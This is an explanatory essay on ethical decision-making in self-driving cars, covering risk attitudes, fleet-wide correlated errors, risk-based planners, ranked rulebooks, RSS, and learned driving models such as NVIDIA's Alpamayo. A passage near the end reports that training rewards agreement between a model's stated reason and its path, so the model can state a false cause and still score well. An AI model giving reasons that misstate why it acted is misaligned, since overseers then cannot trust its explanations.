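Still, people can share responsibility without each being responsible for everything. A company could answer for how its cars treat risk, and an owner for sending the car out with a damaged sensor. Thoma accepts that users usually make the final decision to deploy the machine. Her argument is strongest against the idea that everyone involved is jointly responsible for the same choice. Who must pay compensation is a separate, legal question.

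### Letting owners choose

One way to make a car its owner's proxy is a personal ethics setting, which lets her decide how the car makes moral trade-offs, such as how much weight it gives her own safety compared with that of people outside. Supporters say that a single compulsory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that they should then want adjustable risk settings too, since reasonable people also differ in how cautious they are. If the car has no risk setting and the designers don't know the owner's attitude to risk, they could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a principle Buchak has defended.

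*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers the same choice for AI agents in general. If the agent represents its user, it should copy her attitude to risk. Otherwise, the developers might fix the agent's attitude or let it vary only within narrow limits.

Thoma points out that the charge of paternalism holds only if the choice belongs to the owner. Her own example makes this doubtful, because the passenger is safe whether or not the car changes lanes, so a risk setting would let the passenger decide which strangers to endanger. In a robotaxi it is even less clear whose attitude to risk the car should copy, because the rider would not have been driving.

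Letting owners choose their own settings can also leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that each owner may choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. In that case, owners have a reason to accept a compulsory setting.

Thoma sees more promise in an argument from political neutrality that governments and technology companies should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. Letting individuals decide is one way to stay neutral, but it works best when the risks fall mainly on the person choosing, which is rare in traffic.

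### When every car has the same wrong estimate

The case for risk neutrality in a fleet assumes that the risks its cars face are independent. This is plausible for roadside pedestrians, since whether one stumbles has no effect on whether another does. But the cars run the same software, so if it underestimates the danger of changing lanes, it does so in all of them.

Suppose the designers' figure of 0.1% for a fatal crash when changing lanes is itself uncertain. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is 0.05% and a 20% chance that it is 0.3%. The average is still 0.1%, so a single car has no new reason to act differently. For the fleet, however, the possible results are now far apart:

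| Policy over 100,000 scenes | If the true figure is 0.05% (80% likely) | If it is 0.3% (20% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in lane | 300 deaths | 300 deaths | 300 deaths |
| Always change lanes | 100 deaths | 600 deaths | 200 deaths |

Changing lanes still causes fewer deaths on average, but the chance that it causes twice as many as staying is now about 20%, up from almost zero. Further repetition doesn't reduce this chance. Over a million scenes, changing lanes would cause either 1,000 or 6,000 deaths, against 3,000 for staying. The designer now faces much the same choice as the individual driver, between a safer option and a gamble that is better on average. If caution is reasonable for the driver, it seems reasonable for the designer too. Thoma's argument therefore supports risk neutrality about independent accidents, but not about errors that all the cars share.

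Unlike the driver, the designer can learn from the early results. After 10,000 lane changes, the fleet should have had about 5 fatal crashes if the lower figure is right and about 30 if the higher one is. That difference is large enough to notice. If the company then switched the cars to staying in lane, total deaths in the bad case would fall from 600 to about 330, and the average over both cases would fall to about 146. This only works if someone counts the lane changes as well as the crashes, and the company can change the software quickly.

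### Who bears the risk

People care about who is exposed to danger, as well as how many die. Suppose one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. A machine could pick one of them or toss a coin. The coin seems fairer because it gives both a chance of escaping. Yet expected utility theory values the two options equally, since averaging two equally bad outcomes gives the same value as either one. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. Thoma mentions it but sets it aside to focus on risk aversion.

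A defender of expected utility can reply that harm after a fair toss is a different outcome from harm without one, and less bad. This restores consistency, but the objective function must then score both how the machine decided and what happened to people.

This kind of fairness can lead to more deaths. In the rescue case, the centre could choose the first accident with a probability of one third and the second with a probability of two thirds, giving each of the four victims a one in three chance of rescue. The expected number of people saved would be 1.33, compared with 1.5 if the team always went to the second accident.

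A planner can consider fairness without choosing at random if it calculates how much risk each path would impose on each person. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents an open-source planner that does this. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user. This risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, and the planner uses the highest value along the path. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on the probability of a serious injury in US crash data. It depends on the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle of the collision, but not on anyone's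 age or gender. There are separate models for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Mass matters because the lighter party changes speed more. When a 1.5-tonne car hits a 15-tonne lorry, the car takes about 91% of the combined change in speed.

The planner then discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate this with a car behind cyclists, which has to stay behind them if overtaking would exceed the limit. Among the remaining paths, it picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If every path exceeds the limit, only risk counts. The cost of risk is

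J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

The w's are weights, and the terms represent four ethical principles:

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk over all road users.
- J_E, for equality, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin principle, depends on the greatest harm that any road user could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- J_R, for responsibility, reduces the weight of risks that road users create themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

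To apply this formula to Thoma's lane change, we count each of the four people separately and give death a harm of 1. With equal weights and the responsibility term left out, the first two terms add up to 0.00225 for staying and 0.00117 for changing lanes. The maximin term is the same for both, because either option could kill someone. So this planner would also change lanes. The formula doesn't account for the cautious driver's reason for staying, that two people might die together, because it measures the harm to each person separately.

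The equality term can favour a path that is more dangerous for one person and no safer for anyone else. Suppose one path exposes the passenger to a risk of 1 in a million and a cyclist to 5 in a million. The average is 3 and the difference is 4, so with equal weights the two terms add up to 7. A second path exposes both people to 5 in a million. Its average is 5 and its difference is 0, for a total of 5, so these two terms favour it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The designers could avoid the problem by giving equality less than half the weight of the average.

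Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some from recordings of real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most of the other values were close to zero.

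Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own passengers to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, so levelling down does not seem to have had much effect. It exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to considerably less. The simulated collisions support this less clearly, because the harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the difference between predicted risk and simulated harm partly to inaccuracies in their risk model and partly to the small number of accidents.

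They leave society to decide the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and suggest that different countries or even individuals may want to set them differently. This raises the moral proxy problem again, this time about who sets these parameters.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that critics have argued that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. Their own objection is that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may correctly estimate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver can't predict what the car will do.

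Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore had their planner estimate how predictable the car's movements would be to others. They compared three versions: an egoistic one, which minimised risk from the car's perspective; an altruistic one, which minimised risk from the perspective of other road users; and a collective one, which minimised the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective version reduced the estimated risk for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic one, and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. At T-junctions, where most of the scenarios took place, the collective and egoistic versions both covered about 52 metres on average. The altruistic version covered as little as 46 metres and produced the highest overall risk, because it put the car itself in so much danger.

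These percentages measure a modelled cost, not injuries, and the collective planner was built to minimise that cost. The other vehicles did not react to the car. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's movements, because methods for estimating this are at an early stage. In a merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when they assumed low uncertainty, but slowed down and merged behind both when they assumed moderate or high uncertainty.

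## Ranked rules in place of a single score

A planner that adds up risk, time and comfort lets a gain in one make up for a loss in another. Drivers rarely think of their duties that way. They know they mustn't hit anyone or cross a solid line, and that they should cross the line if that's the only way to avoid hitting someone. Some engineers think a self-driving car should also follow a ranked list of rules, because people's expectations of it come from law, ethics and local custom, which can't be measured in a common unit.

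Such rules conflict on real roads. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, putting the rider's safety above staying in its lane. It also describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The paper interprets this as putting the passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, an order that few people would choose in advance.

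### How a rulebook ranks outcomes

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues explain the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. They wanted a description of correct behaviour precise enough for a regulator to adopt.

Censi and colleagues define a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome is a whole course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road. The choice of function matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed rule gave 0 to a car that stayed below 45 km/h and 1 to any other, a car that had to exceed the limit would have no reason to do so only briefly. Censi and colleagues instead score the time the car spends above the limit, or multiply that time by the size of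 the excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still slows down as much as possible. They don't rule out any outcome entirely, because the car must still choose when every option is bad.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order, which may give two rules the same rank or leave them unranked. The order on rules then produces an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, wherever x breaks a rule more than y does, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more than x does. In symbols, x is at least as good as y if

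for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

If each rule has its own place in a single ranking, the car compares its options on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. But if two rules are not ranked against each other and each option does better on one of them, neither option counts as better.

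Censi and colleagues consider these gaps an advantage. A government could set the few priorities that matter most and leave the rest to manufacturers. They prove that the order on outcomes is always transitive, so a rulebook can't produce the cycles that make a money pump possible. They also prove that a company can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the very bottom without reversing any existing preference. Adding a rule higher up may reverse some.

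### The cyclist example under ranked rules

For the car behind the cyclist, a small rulebook needs three rules, against harm, against crossing the solid line and against delay. The simplest version puts harm first and scores it by the chance of an injury. The car then follows the cyclist without checking the other rules, because following carries a 1 in 10 million chance of injury, compared with 4 or 20 in 10 million for the alternatives.

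As long as passing adds any risk at all, this car will never pass anyone, even if following means an hour's delay. Its preferences are complete and transitive, but they violate the continuity axiom, so no utility function can represent them.

A more practical rulebook tolerates a small risk. Suppose harm counts as a violation only above 5 in 10 million, and the designers leave the line rule and delay unranked against each other:

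| Option | Harm above the limit | Crosses the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: follow | 0 | No | 30 seconds |
| B: squeeze past | 15 in 10 million | No | None |
| C: cross the line | 0 | Yes | 2 seconds |

B ranks below both A and C because it breaks the top rule and they don't. A and C tie on harm, but A does better on the line rule and C does better on delay. The rulebook therefore doesn't rank either above the other, and the car needs another way to choose between them.

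The car follows if the designers rank the line rule above delay, and crosses the line if they rank delay higher. Censi and colleagues also allow designers to give the two rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. The car then crosses if the designers treat a crossing as equivalent to less than 28 seconds of delay. This brings back an exchange rate between a traffic rule and convenience, but it doesn't include injuries.

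The limit of 5 in 10 million is a choice about how much risk is acceptable. With a limit of 3 in 10 million, C would break the harm rule and the car would follow the cyclist instead. Below the limit, the car treats all risks alike unless a lower-ranked rule covers them. The limit also applies to each pass separately, so a fleet that injured 80 cyclists over 200 million passes like C would never have broken its harm rule.

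*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists in automated vehicles about almost the same case. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule, depending on context. This supports ranking harm at the top, but it suggests that no fixed order between avoiding delay and the rule against crossing the line would match their judgement. The interviews are weak evidence of what the public would want, because 12 of the 18 specialists were academics and the researchers found the first participants through their own professional networks.

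Even the highest-ranked rules are open to dispute. Censi and colleagues fed their planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. One of the vehicles was in the car's own lane, driving against the traffic. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the other vehicle, because this gave it more room to slow down. The car instead stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed when the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault. The ranking that best protects a company from blame can therefore differ from the one that best protects the public from severe crashes. Censi and colleagues think that priorities on safety and liability should come from regulation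 after public debate, not from engineers.

### A rule for following distance

A computer cannot apply a rule such as "keep a safe distance" until someone defines it in numbers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance technology maker Mobileye, does this for a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because other vehicles could surround it on a busy motorway and hit it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash.

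The model interprets the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express it in five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

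The first rule becomes a minimum gap. The car in front might suddenly brake hard. The car behind needs time to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a while it responds, then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

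Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 metres while it responds, and reaches 16 m/s. It needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.06 metres, so the gap must be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, the gap would have to be about 51 metres.

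When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must, after the response time, brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm this for movement along the lane.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, a rear car that kept a gap of 25.7 metres would need another 2.8 metres to stop. The designers could assume harder braking, but this quickly makes the car very cautious. If they assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the gap would have to be almost 40 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set these values. RSS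 still requires someone to choose a number that balances safety against progress. But people can measure how hard cars brake and argue about what a driver should expect, which is easier than agreeing on how many seconds of delay are as bad as an injury.

RSS limits what the car may do but does not choose among the actions it allows. Another procedure has to decide whether a car with a safe gap should stay in its lane or overtake.

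### Whether ethics requires gaps in the ranking

A rulebook may leave some options unranked for convenience, but the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should leave some options unranked. His argument starts from results in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists and how well they live. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that several judgements most people find compelling can't all hold in one complete ranking.

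The simplest of these results begins with a group of very happy people. They become slightly happier, and a great many people whose lives are barely worth living join them. Nobody is worse off, so the outcome seems at least as good. Next, everyone gets the same level of welfare, a little above that of the worst off. If enough people joined, this more equal outcome also seems at least as good. Finally, everyone's welfare rises slightly, which is clearly better. By these steps, an enormous population with lives still barely worth living is better than the original group. Yet it also seems that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of that kind, so the four judgements form a cycle.

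Eckersley proposes that a machine should treat some of these comparisons as undecided. He proves that at least two must be, because any three of the four judgements together imply, by transitivity, the opposite of the fourth. Alternatively, the machine could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 100%. At least one judgement therefore has a minimum 25% chance of being broken. For a cycle of n judgements, that minimum is 1/n.

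The proofs are sound, but they give little reason for gaps in a car's preferences, because a car behind a cyclist doesn't affect who will exist in future. Eckersley thinks that life-and-death dilemmas for cars have received too much attention, and that how to trade time against accident risk is a more fruitful question. He expects similar problems with almost any set of competing objectives, but objectives can compete without producing a cycle. A car behind the cyclist that treats an injury as equal to 100 million seconds of delay ranks all three of its options without contradiction. To extend his argument to driving, someone would have to find firm judgements about driving that form a cycle. The policy of ignoring small differences in risk did produce a cycle among the dispatch software's three routes, but that policy is much easier to give up than the judgements about populations.

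A better reason to leave gaps is that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh time against risk. Eckersley similarly argues that a developer would be acting irresponsibly by building a machine that drops one of Arrhenius's judgements, because there is no consensus on which one to drop.

He admits that the biggest difficulty is how a machine should act when it can't rank its options. He suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a better option or treat the options as equally good. For the car behind the cyclist, doing nothing means following her (option A). A person might not answer before the chance to pass is gone. If the car chose at random, it would cross the line to pass some cyclists and not others. Because the tie-break decides what the car does, a company would have to publish it along with the rulebook for people to know how its cars treat cyclists.

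### Traffic law in formal logic

For a planner to follow traffic law, someone has to translate the law into a form a computer can check. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys the attempts. Many use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. It can express, for example, that a car must stop before the junction if the light is red. Researchers have translated parts of German traffic law and the Vienna Convention this way, including rules on following distance, overtaking and right of way. One version, signal temporal logic, also measures the margin by which a car meets or breaks a rule, which gives a rulebook its violation scores.

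Other researchers use deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applies it to RSS, whose original equations don't state the rules in a form that lets a computer derive their consequences. The logical version treats RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

Supporters argue that ranked rules make a car's decisions easier to explain in legal terms. If a car crosses a double line to avoid a collision, its maker can name the rule it broke and the more important rule it was following. A lawyer would recognise this as a justification. A weighted total would show only that one path scored better than another. Manas and colleagues think that self-driving cars will need legally defensible explanations of this kind, especially after accidents.

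Ranked rules also provide a test that outsiders could apply. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts with all the rules in force and, if no path satisfies them, relaxes the least important ones first. The method can also check a path that a car has already taken, and the path fails if the method finds another that breaks the rules less. But the method requires any two rules to be either ranked or equal, so someone has to settle the comparisons that Censi and colleagues wanted to leave open.

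One objection to relying on written rules is that traffic law often uses vague terms, such as a "sufficient" distance, and whoever translates them has to choose a number. Another is that the exact wording of a rule can change the result. Chang and colleagues, who formalised 19 driving rules, give the example of a minimum distance from other vehicles. Suppose one path brings the car 0.5 metres too close once, while another brings it 0.2 metres too close at five separate moments. The second path is better if the score is the worst single violation, but the first is better if the score is the sum of all violations. Both formulas are reasonable readings of the same rule, so an explanation that names only the rule leaves out the choice of formula, which affected the decision.

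Covering exceptions takes more rules. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their production software, but estimated that full coverage of the law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. Nebot and Berrio Perez object that engineers can't foresee every rare situation, and even 200 rules would not solve that problem. A rulebook handles unforeseen situations better than a list of fixed instructions, because it can rank any outcome that its rules can score, but it can't account for anything that no rule mentions.

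Perception errors are the most serious problem. If the software fails to detect the cyclist, the planner gives every path through her position a harm score of zero. If the car then hits her, the planner's log will show no violation of the most important rule.

### Where driving software uses rules now

Hand-written rules remain common. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), modular systems still plan their paths mostly by rules.

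Planners that follow an explicit ranking also exist, at least as prototypes. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, ranked in the order safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. It plans a new path ten times a second and each time records how far the car broke each rule.

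This planner only approximates a strict ranking. Hajieghrary and colleagues add up the violations, square them and give the higher tiers much larger weights. To apply a strict order, the computer would have to solve the problem for the top tier, fix the result and move on to the next tier, which takes too long to repeat ten times a second. If safety had a weight of 10,000 and comfort a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.01 would count as much as a comfort violation of 1. A large enough gain in comfort can therefore outweigh a small loss of safety, as it could with a single score. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result a "priority bias".

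They tested the planner in 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Across 16 rules on safety and traffic law, it complied on average almost exactly as often as the recorded human drivers. It did worse on some rules, complying 2.3 percentage points less often with speed limits and 2.1 points less often with the rule to stay on drivable surfaces. The planner also used the human driver's recorded path as a weak guide, which it would not have on a new road.

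Chang and colleagues also turn ranks into numbers to evaluate driving systems. They give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, then add up the weights of the rules a car breaks. In the cyclist example, harm would have a weight of 4, and the line rule and delay a weight of 1 each. If any delay counts as a violation, following breaks only the delay rule and scores 1, while crossing the line breaks both and scores 2. Following therefore gets the better score, although the rulebook itself ranks neither option above the other.

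Software now also writes some of the rules. *REINS* (2026) describes a planning system with a database of 1,023 rules, which a program compiled from descriptions written by a language model. The system retrieves two or three relevant rules at a time. Automatically generating rules takes less labour than writing them by hand, but a thousand machine-written rules are harder for a regulator or the public to review than nuTonomy's 15.

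Developers also use rules to check planners that learned to drive from data. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) mentions two systems, SafetyNet and InterFuser, that use handwritten rules to check or constrain a learned planner's output. It also reports that the strongest recent planners on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark, combine learning with rule-based selection or refinement. But these planners receive the true positions of everything around the car, so their results don't show how the rules would perform with imperfect perception.

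*ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares each command with the applicable traffic rules and can override the learned planner by braking. The planner can then handle the variety of real traffic, while people can inspect the rules that limit it. However, the rules would explain only the decisions that the check changed. If the planner chose to cross the line behind the cyclist and the check allowed it, the rules would show that crossing was permitted but not why the car crossed.

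*Physical AI* (2026) notes that the check also needs up-to-date estimates of the car's surroundings, justified limits on how wrong those estimates could be, and a fallback for when it finds no safe correction. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a check which uses the same corrupted camera images or map as the planner can repeat the planner's error. A check that stops the car too often does not solve the problem either. ROSE-Drive looks for space that lidar shows as occupied, as well as for objects the system is already tracking. This could catch a cyclist the system isn't tracking, but only if the lidar detected her.

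## Decision procedures learned from human driving and human judgement

Many engineers think good driving is too varied to write down as rules. Drivers slow down when a child near the kerb bends to pick up a ball, or creep into a junction to show they mean to go, but few could state the rule they are following. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI software at Tesla, argued in October 2025 that human values are very hard to put into code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples was a car choosing between driving through a large puddle and entering an empty oncoming lane. He considered entering the lane sensible because the car could detect that it was clear, whereas Chang and colleagues saw the same kind of manoeuvre as putting comfort first.

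### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, developers record what a car's sensors picked up and the path its human driver then took. The network proposes a path for the same recording, and a formula called the loss measures the error. A simple version is

loss = average of (distance between proposed and recorded position)²

over all points on the path and all recordings. Training adjusts the network little by little to reduce the loss. Nobody has to tell the network what a cyclist is or how bad a delay is.

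This loss can produce a dangerous path when good drivers make different choices. Suppose half the recorded drivers stay directly behind the cyclist, and half cross the line and pass her with a gap of 1.5 metres. If the cars are 1.8 metres wide and the cyclist is 0.6 metres wide, the centre of a passing car is 2.7 metres to the side of the cyclist's centre. The path with the smallest average squared error is halfway between the two groups, at 1.35 metres, and leaves a gap of only 15 centimetres, which is more dangerous than anything the recorded drivers did. Newer systems avoid this by learning the whole range of human paths and picking one.

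Imitation also suffers from the compounding errors that Guan and colleagues describe. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the average number of wrong decisions can grow with the square of the length of a trip. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in familiar situations. If each error stayed isolated, the network would make 0.06 errors a minute on average. But in the worst case, every decision after the first error is wrong too, and the network averages about 18 wrong decisions in the first minute and about 70 in the first two.

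Real cars can often recover from mistakes, especially if their training includes recoveries. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the learner drive, asking an expert what to do in the situations it got into, and adding the expert's answers to the training data. Under their assumptions, errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the trip. A poor learner is dangerous on a public road, so developers do much of this training in simulators.

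A network that copies people also copies their attitudes to risk. If most drivers would stay in lane in Thoma's dual carriageway example, a network that copied them accurately would do so in all 100,000 scenes. It would then apply an individual's caution to a whole fleet, which Thoma considers unreasonable.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward formula scores the results. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The network can therefore learn from its own mistakes and may drive better than the people it first copied, but a person has to write the reward formula.

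The chipmaker NVIDIA suggests a deliberately simple first reward for training driving models in its simulator:

reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × leaving the road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

Like H, these weights imply an exchange rate between time and safety. If progress runs from 0 to 1 over a 20-second scene, a collision cancels out the progress made in ten scenes, or 200 seconds. A car that maximised this reward would squeeze past the cyclist. NVIDIA presents the formula as a starting point and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe.

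It is hard to train a network to avoid rare harms with a reward. At a risk of 20 in 10 million, a simulated car would squeeze past 500,000 cyclists on average before it injured one. If the reward penalised only crashes, the network would therefore learn very little about the difference between a gap of 0.8 metres and one of 1.5 metres. Developers can penalise narrow gaps directly, but then they have to decide how bad a narrow gap is.

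### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with what people did and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, pointed out that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every action equally good. A common remedy is to assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option:

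chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(−β × cost)

β measures how strongly drivers respond to differences in cost. Suppose 80% of drivers cross the line when this saves 28 seconds over following the cyclist, but only 50% cross when it saves 14 seconds. An even split means the two options cost the same, so the added risk of 3 in 10 million must be equivalent to a delay of 14 seconds. H is then about 47 million seconds, and the 80% figure gives a β of about 0.1 per second.

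The calculation assumes that drivers know the risks. If they think crossing adds only half as much danger as it does, their true H is about 93 million seconds, the value at which the car in the cyclist example switches from crossing to following. The method also can't show that drivers weigh time and safety fairly, because it measures how much drivers care about a cyclist's safety compared with their own time, and the cyclist might weigh the two differently.

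### How Alpamayo turns images into a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs that anyone can download, combines several of these methods. In its announcement, NVIDIA (2026) claimed that the models and tools would let vehicles act with "humanlike judgment".

The first version, Alpamayo-R1, takes in four images from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), which uses the model's newer name. It also receives the car's recent movements and any text command. From these inputs, a vision-language model with 8.2 billion parameters writes a short chain of causation, usually one sentence linking a driving decision to its cause. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, give the example "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right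 side."

A smaller component, called the action expert, then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a series of accelerations and curvatures in ten steps. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the formula used to train it. The developers mix a recorded human action a with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t) × ε + t × a

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action), and the action expert learns to predict the direction from noise to action, a − ε. Different random numbers lead to different paths, so the model can follow the cyclist in one run and cross the line in another without averaging the two. If half the drivers in the data crossed, a model that copied them accurately would cross about half the time. Eckersley listed random choice as one way to act when options are unranked, but here it would result from the training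 data without anyone deciding on it.

The action expert uses the vision-language model's internal representation of both the images and the sentence, so the path can depend on things the sentence doesn't mention. Manalu and colleagues found only a weak link between the path and the sentence. Other learned systems produce the reasons after the decision. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses among four actions and then feeds its choice into the part that selects the reasons.

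### Where the reasons come from

To teach the model to write reasons, NVIDIA needed recordings of human driving with reasons attached. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how annotators wrote some of these reasons. An annotator watches two seconds of a drive and marks what matters in the scene, then watches the next six seconds. If the driving was illegal or unsafe, the annotator discards the clip. Otherwise, the annotator picks the driver's decision from a fixed list and writes a reason for it based on what was visible beforehand.

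The list contains seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. They cover all three options for a car behind the cyclist: following the road user ahead, moving over within the lane, and briefly crossing a lane line to get around an obstacle. But if annotators discard clips of drivers crossing a solid line because it is illegal, the training data will contain few examples of option C.

Vision-language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the reasons, and people were to verify about 10% of the data. In both cases, the reason comes from an observer of the recording, so the driver may have braked for something else.

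The model first learns to imitate these sentences and the recorded paths. *Alpamayo-R1* lists several weaknesses of imitation alone, such as citing causes that aren't in the scene or writing a sentence that contradicts the path. NVIDIA's researchers therefore added reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several pairs of a sentence and a path, and training favours those that score above the group's average on three measures:

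- A large reasoning model grades the sentence from 0 to 5 against the reference sentence.
- A rule-based check gives 1 if the decision in the sentence matches the car's movement, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A score for the path penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

The rule-based check tests the stated decision but not the stated cause. A car that braked for a red light but wrote that it was slowing for a cyclist would pass this check, although the grader might notice the error. Reinforcement learning improved the grades by 45% and the match between sentence and path by 37%. Since training rewarded both measures directly, these gains don't show that the sentences give the true causes.

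Training with reasons improved the paths slightly. In difficult scenes, the error fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres compared with a version trained only on paths. But the researchers sampled six paths and measured the error only for the one closest to the human driver's. A car on the road has to pick one path without knowing which is closest to what a human would do.

### From Alpamayo-R1 to 1.5

NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026. The model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), shows several changes:

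| | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 |
| Written reasons in the training data | 700,000 | 3 million |
| Reinforcement learning | Not in the released model | Yes |
| Text input | Commands | Commands, navigation guidance and questions |
| Cameras | Four | Four by default, but the number can vary |

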